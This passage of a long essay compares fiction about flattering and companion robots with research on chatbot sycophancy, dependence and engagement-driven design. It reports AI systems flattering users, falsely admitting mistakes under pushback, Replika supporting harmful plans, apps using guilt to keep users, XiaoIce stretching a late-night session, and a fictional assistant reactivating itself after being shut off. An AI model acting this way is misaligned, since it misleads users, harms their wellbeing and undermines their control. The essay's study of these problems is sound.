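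They also suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply. A stranger may notice that the man skipping the wedding is being petty, but the man himself probably won't. Any chat app that learns from its users' ratings relies on people judging replies to their own messages.

### What the raters liked

Researchers at Anthropic found early evidence that people reward agreement (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument, poem or piece of mathematics more when the user said they liked it, and less when the user said they disliked it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were unsure, an assistant's accuracy could fall by up to 27 percent. When the user replied "I don't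 think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

The team then examined 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference-training data. They used a language model to describe how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model to find which features predicted the human choice. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which would take an even split to 56 percent (the middle row of the table). Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies, so they were not simply choosing flattery over fact. When Sharma and colleagues pushed replies towards higher scores from the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

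Preference training may not be the only cause of flattery. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues compared 13 versions of openly available models, from raw text predictors to finished assistants. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the sentence changed the model's odds. Even the raw models shifted towards the suggested answer, and more so when it came from a professor than from a source with a poor record. This deference seems to come from human writing, in which professors are usually worth listening to.

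Backing down in conversation has a different origin. The raw models mostly kept their answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every version with further training dropped them more often. Some of those versions had only been trained to imitate sample replies and had not yet gone through preference training. Yao and colleagues therefore give some support to the explanation based on human approval, but they also suggest that a model can learn to yield before anybody rates it.

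### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of a company accidentally making a chatbot more flattering is that of ChatGPT, a general assistant. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of gushing praise. According to Axios' *AI sycophancy*, some on Reddit described the bot cheering people on for coming off their medication, with lines such as "I am so proud of you." Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that "It glazes too much" (slang for fawning). OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

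OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already said that the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

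Before release, the new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the version because users liked it. It later called that the wrong decision. The company had not set out to flatter users, and those in the trial had not complained, so the usual signs of a faulty product were missing.

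OpenAI said that a chatbot's memory of its user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory does so in general. Companion apps depend on memory more than most products do.

### What flattery does to the flattered

The best evidence on how flattery affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The study first compared 11 language models with human advisers on about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice. The humans endorsed what the person had done or planned 39 percent of the time, and the models' average was 48 percent higher. This probably means 48 percentage points, since the paper's chart measures the difference from the human 39 percent, which would put the models at around 87 percent.

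The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. The flattery was seldom crude. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who asked a model about having spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to stem from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

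Next, 2,405 people took part in three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with one of two chatbots. According to the preprint of the same name (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), both were GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

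After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were also about half a point, or roughly 10 percent, less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In the imagined quarrels, that willingness was 28 and 21 percent lower. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read the flattering one.

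People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. They called the two kinds of chatbot objective equally often. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply affected their judgement of the quarrel.

Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Each result therefore compares a flattering chatbot with a critical one, and part of the difference may come from the effect of the critical one. People's preference for the flattering chatbot is also weaker evidence than a preference over a tactful friend would be, because the alternative told them they were in the wrong. The participants were all American, and apart from their messages, the study recorded their intentions, not their actions.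 Within those limits, the results come close to Nathanael's choice between Clara and Olimpia. They also fit Herbie's clever victims, since flattery swayed people whatever their personality, background or attitude to AI.

### The companion apps themselves

Unlike these models, the two apps tested in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) play romantic partners. The nine simulated users, built with the help of a clinical psychologist, included people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, and one "incel", a man from an online subculture that blames women for its members' lack of partners. A language model played each user in conversation with a paid Replika account set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode, and a second model labelled Replika's replies.

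Of 1,674 replies, 90.9 percent were supportive or echoed what the user had said. Only 23, or 1.4 percent, refused something or set a limit, and 18 of those went to the incel. None went to the depressed users, a man and a woman. The labelling model classified 15.2 percent of replies as harmful. When a user with post-traumatic stress described drinking every night to manage flashbacks, Replika answered, "I'll support you and help you keep this going." But Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenarios on active suicidal thoughts, or in those written specifically for the anxious users. Under the same procedure, 35.7 percent of Character.AI's replies were classified as harmful.

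The 90.9 percent figure includes ordinary kindness, and about a quarter of what the simulated users said was constructive, so it is not a rate of sycophancy. The harm figures don't show how often real users receive harmful replies, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be risky and did not compare the replies with a human friend's. A companion that is supportive in nearly every situation will also be supportive when a user plans something dangerous. The most telling figure is that when simulated users announced such plans, 71.8 percent of the supportive replies were harmful.

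Juneja and Lomidze tested the apps from outside, so they couldn't tell which part of the system made the apps agreeable. It may have been preference training or the persona, since a devoted partner has to agree often to stay in character.

Warmth may be hard to separate from flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports three studies in which 877 people rated conversations between a chatbot and a user. Chatbots that people found more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic to them. Raters disliked obsequiousness but liked the chatbot's excitement. A company that removed everything its users might call sycophantic could also remove some of the warmth they came for.

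Alex Cardinell, the chief executive of the companion app Nomi, has a different explanation for why flattery persists. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, he calls flattery the hardest problem left in companion AI, and says he has spoken with more than 10,000 of his users. He thinks models affirm whatever a user tells them because they have no "internal concept of truth". Sara Megan Kay, who calls her Replika, Jack, her husband, told Axios that he is agreeable by nature but isn't afraid to tell her no. She counts this in his favour, much as Hoffmann's young men wanted sweethearts who sometimes answered back. Her account and the test results can both be true, since a companion that objects now and then may still agree nearly all the time.

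### Herbie's reason and a model's

Cardinell's explanation would make Herbie a poor match for real models, because Herbie knows the truth and hides it. But one of Sharma's experiments suggests that a model can be closer to Herbie than that. The team took 15 famous poems whose poets every assistant could name correctly when asked, then requested an analysis of each poem while crediting it to the wrong poet. The assistants frequently went along with the mistake without correcting it. One, for example, discussed John Donne's "Song" as a work by Sylvia Plath.

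But Herbie and a language model flatter for different reasons. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that "sycophancy" has traditionally meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes somebody with a motive. Herbie is insincere on purpose, though he gains nothing. He looks into Calvin's mind, sees what the truth would do to her and chooses a lie. Nothing shows that a language model does anything comparable when it credits Donne's poem to Plath. Training on human writing, and then on human approval, made the agreeable continuation more likely, and that is enough to explain it.

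Asimov therefore got the outcome right and the cause mostly wrong. A reader who learned about flattery from Herbie would look for a bad rule to rewrite, and sometimes there is one. The chatbot in the *Science* experiment flattered because its instructions required it to, and a companion told to be endlessly supportive is somewhat like Herbie. But OpenAI had no such rule in April 2025. It had weighted different kinds of feedback badly, and it discovered the problem only after release. The remedies differ as well. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from a reply's score whenever it endorses a false belief, which requires a reliable way of detecting agreement. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

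The likeness still holds at a more general level. Herbie's law, as he understands it, makes him responsible for how people feel when he answers them, and the ratings used in preference training mostly record the same thing. They don't capture later harm, such as when someone loses a brother weeks after following an encouraging reply. Asimov saw that a machine built to spare people pain would harm them if it considered only the pain it could foresee, and this applies beyond robots and their laws.

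*Blade Runner 2049* comes closer to the cause, since its flatterer is a product and the company has noticed what sells. But it has less claim to foresight, because it came out after Replika and in the same year as the paper that Sharma and colleagues cite for training on human feedback. Villeneuve also shows the company deciding in advance what customers want to hear, whereas in preference training, customers or people hired to stand in for them teach the model by choosing the responses they prefer. None of the three stories contains anything like that. Hoffmann's comes nearest, because Nathanael fills Olimpia's silences with his own opinions, but she learns nothing from him.

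Calvin destroys Herbie by confronting him with the harm his kindness has done. When Sharma's team told Claude 1.3 it was wrong, it apologised whether or not it had made a mistake.

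## Did fiction foresee that owners would come to depend on them?

Susan Calvin appears again in Asimov's "Satisfaction Guaranteed" (1951), published ten years after "Liar!". Again, a robot causes trouble by being kind in order to obey the First Law, and this time its kindness makes a woman fall in love with it.

### Two home trials

U.S. Robots wants people to accept robots in their homes, so Larry Belmont, an employee, leaves an experimental household model with his wife Claire while he is away. The robot, Tony, looks like a handsome man, and Claire doesn't want him in the house. Tony notices that she has a low opinion of herself, so he redecorates the rooms and gives her a new look. Finally he kisses her where he knows the neighbours will see. Claire gains the confidence he meant to give her, but she has fallen in love with him, and when the company takes him back she becomes depressed.

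The company decides to redesign the model because it can't sell a robot that seems to fall in love with its owner. Tony counted Claire's low opinion of herself as harm, so the First Law obliged him to cure it, which he did by acting as her lover. Calvin thinks the redesign misses the point, because a woman may love a robot however engineers change its behavior. Asimov had seen that people can become dependent on a companion that has no feelings for them.

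Maria Schrader's German film *I'm Your Man* (2021), which she adapted from a story by Emma Braslavsky, is also about a home trial. To get funding for her research, Alma, an archaeologist in Berlin, agrees to live for three weeks with Tom, a robot designed to be her ideal partner. She must then write an expert opinion on whether the authorities should allow such partners. She treats Tom as a nuisance at first, but he adapts to her, and she falls for him before sending him away.

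In her assessment, Alma grants that a tailor-made robot can replace a husband or wife and may even seem the better partner. It satisfies people's longings, ends their loneliness and makes them happy. She objects to having every need met at the push of a button, because she thinks unfulfilled longing and the endless pursuit of happiness make people human. She predicts that if society accepts robots as spouses, it will produce addicts who are sated and weary from constant fulfilment and affirmation and have no reason to face ordinary people, endure conflict or change. She expects anyone who lives with such a robot for long to become incapable of normal human contact, and she advises against approving the robots.

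Schrader complicates this argument. Another tester, a lawyer whom other people have always rejected, tells Alma that he has never been as happy as he is with his robot. Alma herself goes looking for Tom after he has gone.

The film came out four years after Replika, so it could not have predicted the app. But it came out before most of the research on how AI companions affect people, and Alma's predictions are specific enough to check.

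### Relief from loneliness

Alma is right that an artificial companion can make people less lonely, at least briefly. In an experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion called Jessie, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Among those who talked to Jessie, the average loneliness score fell from 33.5 to 26.8, a quarter of a standard deviation. Chatting with a person reduced loneliness by almost the same amount. YouTube made no clear difference, and people who did nothing ended up lonelier.

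The human partner was a stranger from the same website, so the result doesn't put Jessie on a level with a friend. The groups were also small, with between 32 and 58 people each, because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension question. (The pattern was the same when they put those people back in.)

A second, week-long experiment compared 314 people who completed seven daily 15-minute sessions with a companion to 362 who only filled in surveys. The companion consistently reduced loneliness. A further study found that this relief depended mainly on whether people felt heard, and less on the chatbot's conversational skill. Over a longer period, talking to a person may help more. A 2026 review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes an experiment in which a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than a highly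 supportive chatbot did.

### A month of daily conversations

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle. Participants did this for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, the same length as Alma's trial. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance, so the activity can explain a difference at the end. Among the 155 people who finished, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends.

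Replika was also less habit-forming than the word games. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey (22 percent) had kept using it for at least a few days, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62 percent). Only six people were still talking to their Replika.

One result goes against Alma's prediction that owners would be satisfied. After one week and after two, the Replika group scored higher than the players on wanting company, support or someone to talk to, though the gap had closed by the end of the study. Guingrich and Graziano read this as a wish to connect with other people. But their questions didn't specify people, so some participants may have wanted to talk to the chatbot.

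People who saw Replika as more human also reported that it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better. This is a correlation between two sets of opinions, and the same people did not differ from the others on a separate questionnaire about social health.

The clearest sign of dependence in a randomised trial comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, found the pattern of activity inside a language model that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour. By adding or subtracting that pattern as the model wrote, they made five versions, from cold and formal to very affectionate. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

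After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was four points. Yet people who talked to the warm versions were six points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek an AI companion in future. The effects were greatest for moderately warm models, since people found the most affectionate one off-putting. A developer who relied on ratings of single conversations, as in the preference training that encourages flattery, would therefore favour warm models, even though their appeal partly wears off and users remain attached to them.

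Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction research, which separates liking something from wanting it. They sorted participants by how both had changed over the month, and 23 percent had come to want the AI more while liking it less. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a modest rise in sadness at the end of a chat could put someone in this group, and many people who talked to the cold versions were in it too. The researchers estimated that warmth added one such person for every 23 exposed to it, or about four in a hundred. The estimate rose to one in 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

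The same trial helps to explain why a companion can seem helpful after 15 minutes but useless after a month. The warm versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold ones did, but this benefit faded with repetition. At the end of the month, warmth made no detectable difference on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing. Alma expected robots to make people happy and then spoil them, but the gain in happiness in this trial was slight.

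### Who talks the longest

Participants in most trials talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day because researchers have asked them to. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It shows what may happen to people who use a chatbot for longer than required. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to open-ended, personal or impersonal topics. A personal prompt might ask what the participant was most grateful for, and an impersonal one might be about how historical events shaped modern technology.

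On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out the season or the holidays as the cause. Emotional dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03, where zero would mean no link), socialised less (−0.05) and were more emotionally dependent (0.10), even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. Guingrich and Graziano, who discuss the trial, call such effects statistically significant but small. People who had already used companion apps were also more likely to become dependent.

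The researchers randomly assigned the topics and voices, but participants chose how much extra time to spend talking. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. By the fourth, he is lonelier and has talked to ChatGPT for half an hour every night because the flat is empty. The results count him as a heavy user who became lonelier, although the chatbot may have done him no harm or even helped. Adjusting for how lonely he was on the first day doesn't solve this, because the breakup came later.

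When people were randomly assigned to different kinds of conversation, the results were less like the stories. Those assigned to personal conversations became lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less emotionally dependent. Voice was associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, although one might expect it to bind people more closely, and this advantage disappeared with heavy use. But Kirk's team found that people relied on the AI more when they discussed emotional subjects, by almost nine points out of 100. The two trials used different prompts and measures, and neither settles whether intimate talk itself creates dependence.

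A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at how people used ChatGPT of their own accord. Software scanned more than three million conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name, and no human read them. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. They also received 4,076 survey responses. Most users in both groups didn't consider ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence.

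OpenAI employees led this study of OpenAI's own product, and people chose whether to answer its pop-up survey. ChatGPT is also an assistant rather than a companion app, so the share of emotionally involved users is probably higher on Replika. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so even a very small share of them would be many people.

### Lonely people choose companions

Surveys of companion users often find that they are lonelier than other people. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 90 percent of the student Replika users in the Stanford survey mentioned earlier were lonely, a much higher rate than in comparable groups of students. The rate could be this high even if Replika didn't make anyone lonely.

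In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 300 are lonely. One in five of the lonely adults downloads a companion app, as does one in 20 of the others, so 60 of its 95 users are lonely. That is 63 percent, compared with about 27 percent of non-users, even though the app has changed nobody's feelings. If it then cured ten of its lonely users, 53 percent of its users would still be lonely, and a survey would make the app look harmful even though it had helped.

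The bias can also favour the app. De Freitas and colleagues analysed app-store reviews of Replika and found that 19.5 percent mentioned loneliness. Those reviews averaged 4.7 stars, compared with just under 4 for the rest. People whom the companion didn't help may have deleted it without writing a review.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. Because the research surveyed each person only once, it can't separate the possibility that companions made these people unhappy from the possibility that they were already unhappy and turned to companions for that reason.

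### Following users for a year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier afterwards. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't predict any loss of connection.

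The result therefore depends on the questionnaire, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says people readily accept that loneliness leads to chatbot use but are more surprised that chatbot use might lead to loneliness. If both are true, loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other.

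In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, most of whom were in a relationship with a human, and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the time of the first survey were more likely to be using it for companionship a year later, regardless of why they had started using it. Theodore's attachment in *Her* develops in much the same way.

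Heavy use at the start didn't by itself predict lower wellbeing a year later, but people who kept up heavy use did report lower wellbeing. Less time with other people accounted for much of this link. People who used the chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a correlation-like coefficient of about −0.15), and those who spent less time with others were less happy. The indirect link from early use through continued use to lower wellbeing was very weak, at −0.02 to −0.03.

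This is the closest thing to evidence for Alma's claim that owners will withdraw from people, but it falls well short of showing that they become incapable of human contact. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and wellbeing. The results would look the same if people first lost touch with friends, for example by moving to a new city, and then used the app more and became unhappier. Also, 63 percent of the original participants didn't take part again, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but they couldn't know what happened to the people who dropped out.

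### Owners who feel needed

Dependence can take the form of worrying about the companion, which questionnaires about loneliness don't detect. Around 2022, a Replika user wrote on Reddit about realising that the companion's existence relied on their conversations. The user knew it was a program but felt negligent for having created it, and asked, "How do I ensure my AI is able to go on without me"? A day later the user still hadn't been able to talk to the companion.

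Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, quote the post and cite earlier research in which Replika users felt compelled to attend to their companion's needs, and felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" it if they deleted their account or stopped using it. A companion that claims to be hurt can make this worse, and some apps have the companion say so to discourage people from leaving. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) also found that people who saw the AI as a genuine companion were upset when it didn't give them the attention they expected, and that some worried whether they had done enough to return its care.

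Neither Claire nor Alma depends on her robot in this way. Claire wants Tony back for her own sake, and Alma's prediction is about people who take without having to give. Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) comes much closer. In the story, owners keep looking after their digital pets for years after the company that sold them has closed, even though this harms their careers and relationships, because the pets have nobody else. Chiang's pets have minds that can grow and suffer, so their owners' sense of duty is reasonable. The Replika user felt a similar duty without knowing whether the companion had a mind.

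Accounts like these show that the experience occurs and what it is like, but not how common it is. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), which also recruited people on Reddit, acknowledges that such forums over-represent users who are already invested in their companions. It also acknowledges that users' recollections can't show whether companions cause isolation or relieve it.

Many posts on the forums are also happy. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used three language models to classify 5,504 Reddit posts from companion communities. Of the 2,500 posts about the writer's own companion, 33 percent expressed positive feelings, 18 percent negative and 16 percent a mixture, while the rest expressed no feelings. Fabes had searched for words such as "attached" and "soulmate", so the sample leans towards strong feelings of either kind.

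Many contented users understand what they are doing. Sara Megan Kay, who calls her Replika her husband, told Axios that she had spent years trying to get what she needed from the people in her life. She said most people who choose AI companionship know what they are getting into. "We're lonely, not stupid," she said. Her position resembles that of the lawyer in *I'm Your Man*. Both have already lived with plenty of unfulfilled longing, so telling them that it makes people human is a weak answer.

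Benefit and harm can also go together. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study by Yuan and colleagues that used interviews and compared people's social media posts over time. Users described emotional support and a chance to practise dealing with people, but companion users' posts also showed increases in several kinds of distress.

### The average owner and the heavy one

Alma's society of addicts is a poor description of the people in chatbot trials and surveys. The average person in a trial doesn't become dependent on a chatbot. Most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants stopped using Replika once they were no longer paid, and Fang's scored near the bottom of the dependence scale. Axios reports a survey of young adults in the United States and Britain in which nearly 80 percent had used chatbots for companionship. Under 10 percent of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional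 bond with an AI, and that was the age group with the highest rate of attachment.

Her forecast is more accurate for a minority of users. Some people do come to want a companion more as they enjoy it less, and the heaviest users tend to be lonelier and to see less of other people. But she imagines addicts who are tired of having everything they want, whereas the people in Kirk's trial felt less understood as the weeks passed and still wanted to continue. Their dissatisfaction is closer to how addiction usually works.

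This minority is probably larger among the apps' actual customers than in the trials. In Fang's trial, the best known, participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Character.AI's chief executive has put the average for its active users at about 120 minutes, though very heavy users may inflate that figure. If it is roughly right, the heaviest user in Fang's trial spent less than a quarter as long on ChatGPT as the average Character.AI user spends on the app. Researchers could not ethically assign people to two hours a day for a year. These studies also recruited adults, so they provide little evidence about teenagers.

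The evidence of harm is most consistent among people who use chatbots a great deal, and weakest among people whom researchers randomly assigned to try one. Lighter users may have reason to worry too, since Folk and Dunn found that even small increases in use predicted loneliness on their single-question measure.

Asimov and Schrader both wrote about people who didn't seek out a companion. Claire doesn't want a robot in the house, and Alma takes one in for the sake of her research budget, so they resemble paid volunteers in a trial more than people who download Replika because they are lonely. But both fall in love within weeks, which volunteers seldom do. A story in which Claire lost interest in Tony would have better predicted the average trial participant's response. The lawyer in Schrader's film, a minor character who had wanted a partner all his life, most resembles the apps' devoted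 users.

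## Did fiction foresee companions designed to keep people talking and paying?

In "Satisfaction Guaranteed", Claire Belmont falls in love with her household robot, and U.S. Robots treats this as a fault that would hurt sales. A company that sells companions might well call it a success, because a customer in love comes back and may pay for more. To foresee the apps, a writer had to imagine a seller who gains from the owner's continuing need and show how that changes the companion's behaviour.

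Foreseeing companions designed to keep people talking and paying is a lot to ask of a love story. Knox and colleagues searched science fiction, news and expert discussion for harmful traits in AI companions, and they included fiction because they think it can identify risks long before academics do. But several of the causes they list for those traits are business matters, such as commercial incentives, short product cycles and optimising for engagement.

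### Sellers with designs on the customer

In Philip K. Dick's "Nanny" (1955), every family has a robot to look after the children, and Tom and Mary Fields can't imagine life without theirs. At night it goes out to the back yard and fights the neighbours' Nanny, a different model. The Fieldses pay for repairs and hear that they ought to upgrade. Then a much larger Nanny destroys theirs in the park. Tom buys the toughest one available, it destroys another family's, and that family's father goes looking for a bigger one. The owners don't know that the manufacturers have programmed the machines to fight. The fan guide The World Dick Made calls this a cycle of planned obsolescence.

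Dick understood that a maker might build something into a trusted household companion that works against its buyers, but he was wrong about the method. His manufacturers profit by wrecking the product, whereas an app company usually loses a customer if the companion breaks. A reviewer at Philip K. Dick Fans liked that the Nanny never speaks, but real companion apps keep users almost entirely by talking.

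Douglas Adams saw that a company might give a product a personality to sell it, even if the personality made the product worse to live with. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a 1978 BBC radio comedy that he turned into a novel the following year, the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation sells products with "Genuine People Personalities". Its marketing division defines a robot as "Your Plastic Pal Who's Fun to Be With". The doors on one spaceship sigh with pleasure when people walk through them, and the ship's computer is so cheerful that the crew can't bear it. Marvin, a failed prototype, has an enormous brain and severe depression, and the crew send him on menial errands. The joke depends on everyone hating these products, so Adams had no reason to ask what happens when customers like them.

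Ken Liu's "The Perfect Match", which Lightspeed published in 2012, comes closest to the apps. Tilly is an assistant rather than a companion, but she has an affectionate, playful voice and runs most of the life of Sai, a paralegal. She chooses the music he wakes up to, finds him girlfriends and guides him through the breakups. Centillion, the company behind her, makes its money from advertising. When Sai wants to make coffee, Tilly sends him to a new smoothie place and offers a coupon. When he says he doesn't feel like spending more money, she replies that his savings are on target and that she has plotted how much he should consume each day.

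Liu also imagined what such a product would do when its user wanted a break. Sai turns Tilly off in the middle of a date, and she warns him that gaps will leave his profile incomplete. Later that evening he asks her to shut down for the night. She objects that her advice will get worse, but he switches off the phone. In the morning she wakes him by playing Miles Davis. Centillion has added a fail-safe that restores its access to his life, assuming that most users would want one.

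Sai joins a neighbour's plot to destroy Tilly with a virus. Centillion catches them, and its founder, Christian Rinn, offers them jobs. Rinn argues that a service can't find what matters to people without knowing all about them, that people can no longer manage without such services, and that whatever replaced Centillion would probably be worse. He asks Sai for his mother's phone number, and Sai has to stop himself from reaching for the phone. At the end Sai tells Tilly to turn herself off for the night, and a red light keeps blinking in the dark.

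Ken Liu's "The Perfect Match" came out in 2012, two years before XiaoIce and five before Replika. Search companies were already rich from selling their users' attention to advertisers, and Liu worked out how such a business would use a friendly voice. But Tilly, the story's AI assistant, sells other firms' smoothies and desserts, and she never tells Sai, her user, that she would miss him.

### The companion who leaves

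In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), Theodore Twombly buys Samantha, an operating system, after seeing an advertisement. The company that made her then all but disappears from the story. Samantha doesn't try to sell him anything or ask him to stay up later. Eventually she tells him that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. Then she and the other operating systems leave for some form of existence that humans can't reach.

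Quartz's *The movie 'Her' imagined perfect AI companions. We built manipulative ones instead* (2025) argues that the film's great mistake was failing to foresee companions designed to keep people talking and paying. It describes Samantha as "effortlessly worth coming back to", whereas real companions use guilt to keep people from leaving. It argues that the business model, not the technology, makes her a fantasy. In its view, no company would build a companion that lets its user go gracefully and puts his wellbeing ahead of his screen time, because that would be "a product missing out on revenue".

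Quartz is right that Jonze left out the seller's interest. The film's ending would be a disaster for the company selling Samantha, since all of its companions abandon customers who adore them, yet Jonze shows no one asking for a refund. But the claim that no company would build a Samantha can now be tested against some evidence of how companies behave.

### Counting turns

Microsoft made length of conversation an explicit goal for XiaoIce. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) measure success by conversation turns per session, the average number of turns that a user and the chatbot exchange before the session ends. They write that a higher number means the chatbot is better engaged. At each turn the system chose either a type of activity, such as chatting about music, or a particular reply, and the designers' stated objective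 was to maximize the expected number of turns. The average was 5 when XiaoIce launched in 2014, 19 by August 2015 and 23 a year later, more than the team found in conversations between humans.

Zhou and colleagues knew that such a target could be met with tricks. A chatbot that keeps saying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, but few people will want to talk to it again. So they averaged conversation length over one to six months of use by millions of people, and also tracked the number of active users, because people who give up on a chatbot drop out of the average. They added skills, such as controlling smart devices, that shortened conversations by getting things done, because they believed usefulness would strengthen the bond with users over time.

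Session length can't distinguish a user who is enjoying herself from one who can't stop. XiaoIce's longest session on record in China lasted 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) presents sessions of this length as evidence of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives. In their own paper, Zhou and colleagues express more pride than worry, but they did set a 30-minute limit on sessions to force users to take breaks for their health.

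One conversation published as a success shows the difficulty. A woman who has been waiting for a late train tells XiaoIce that she is exhausted and says good night. XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet. A few turns later she says good night again, "seriously" this time, and it says it is almost time to say good morning. They go on for more than 30 turns, about loneliness and the boyfriend she has broken up with. She seems glad of the company, but the session would have scored just as well if she had really needed sleep. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbot assistants growing more sophisticated*, a XiaoIce engineer told Chinese television that people use it mostly after midnight, when they hesitate to bother their friends.

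Long sessions don't guarantee that people will come back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examines the records of Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot. The tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions, and the tenth with the most sessions had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and people who binge on a novelty may differ from people who drop in every day. Still, a company can't assume that prolonging a conversation serves its long-term interest.

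### Training on who stays

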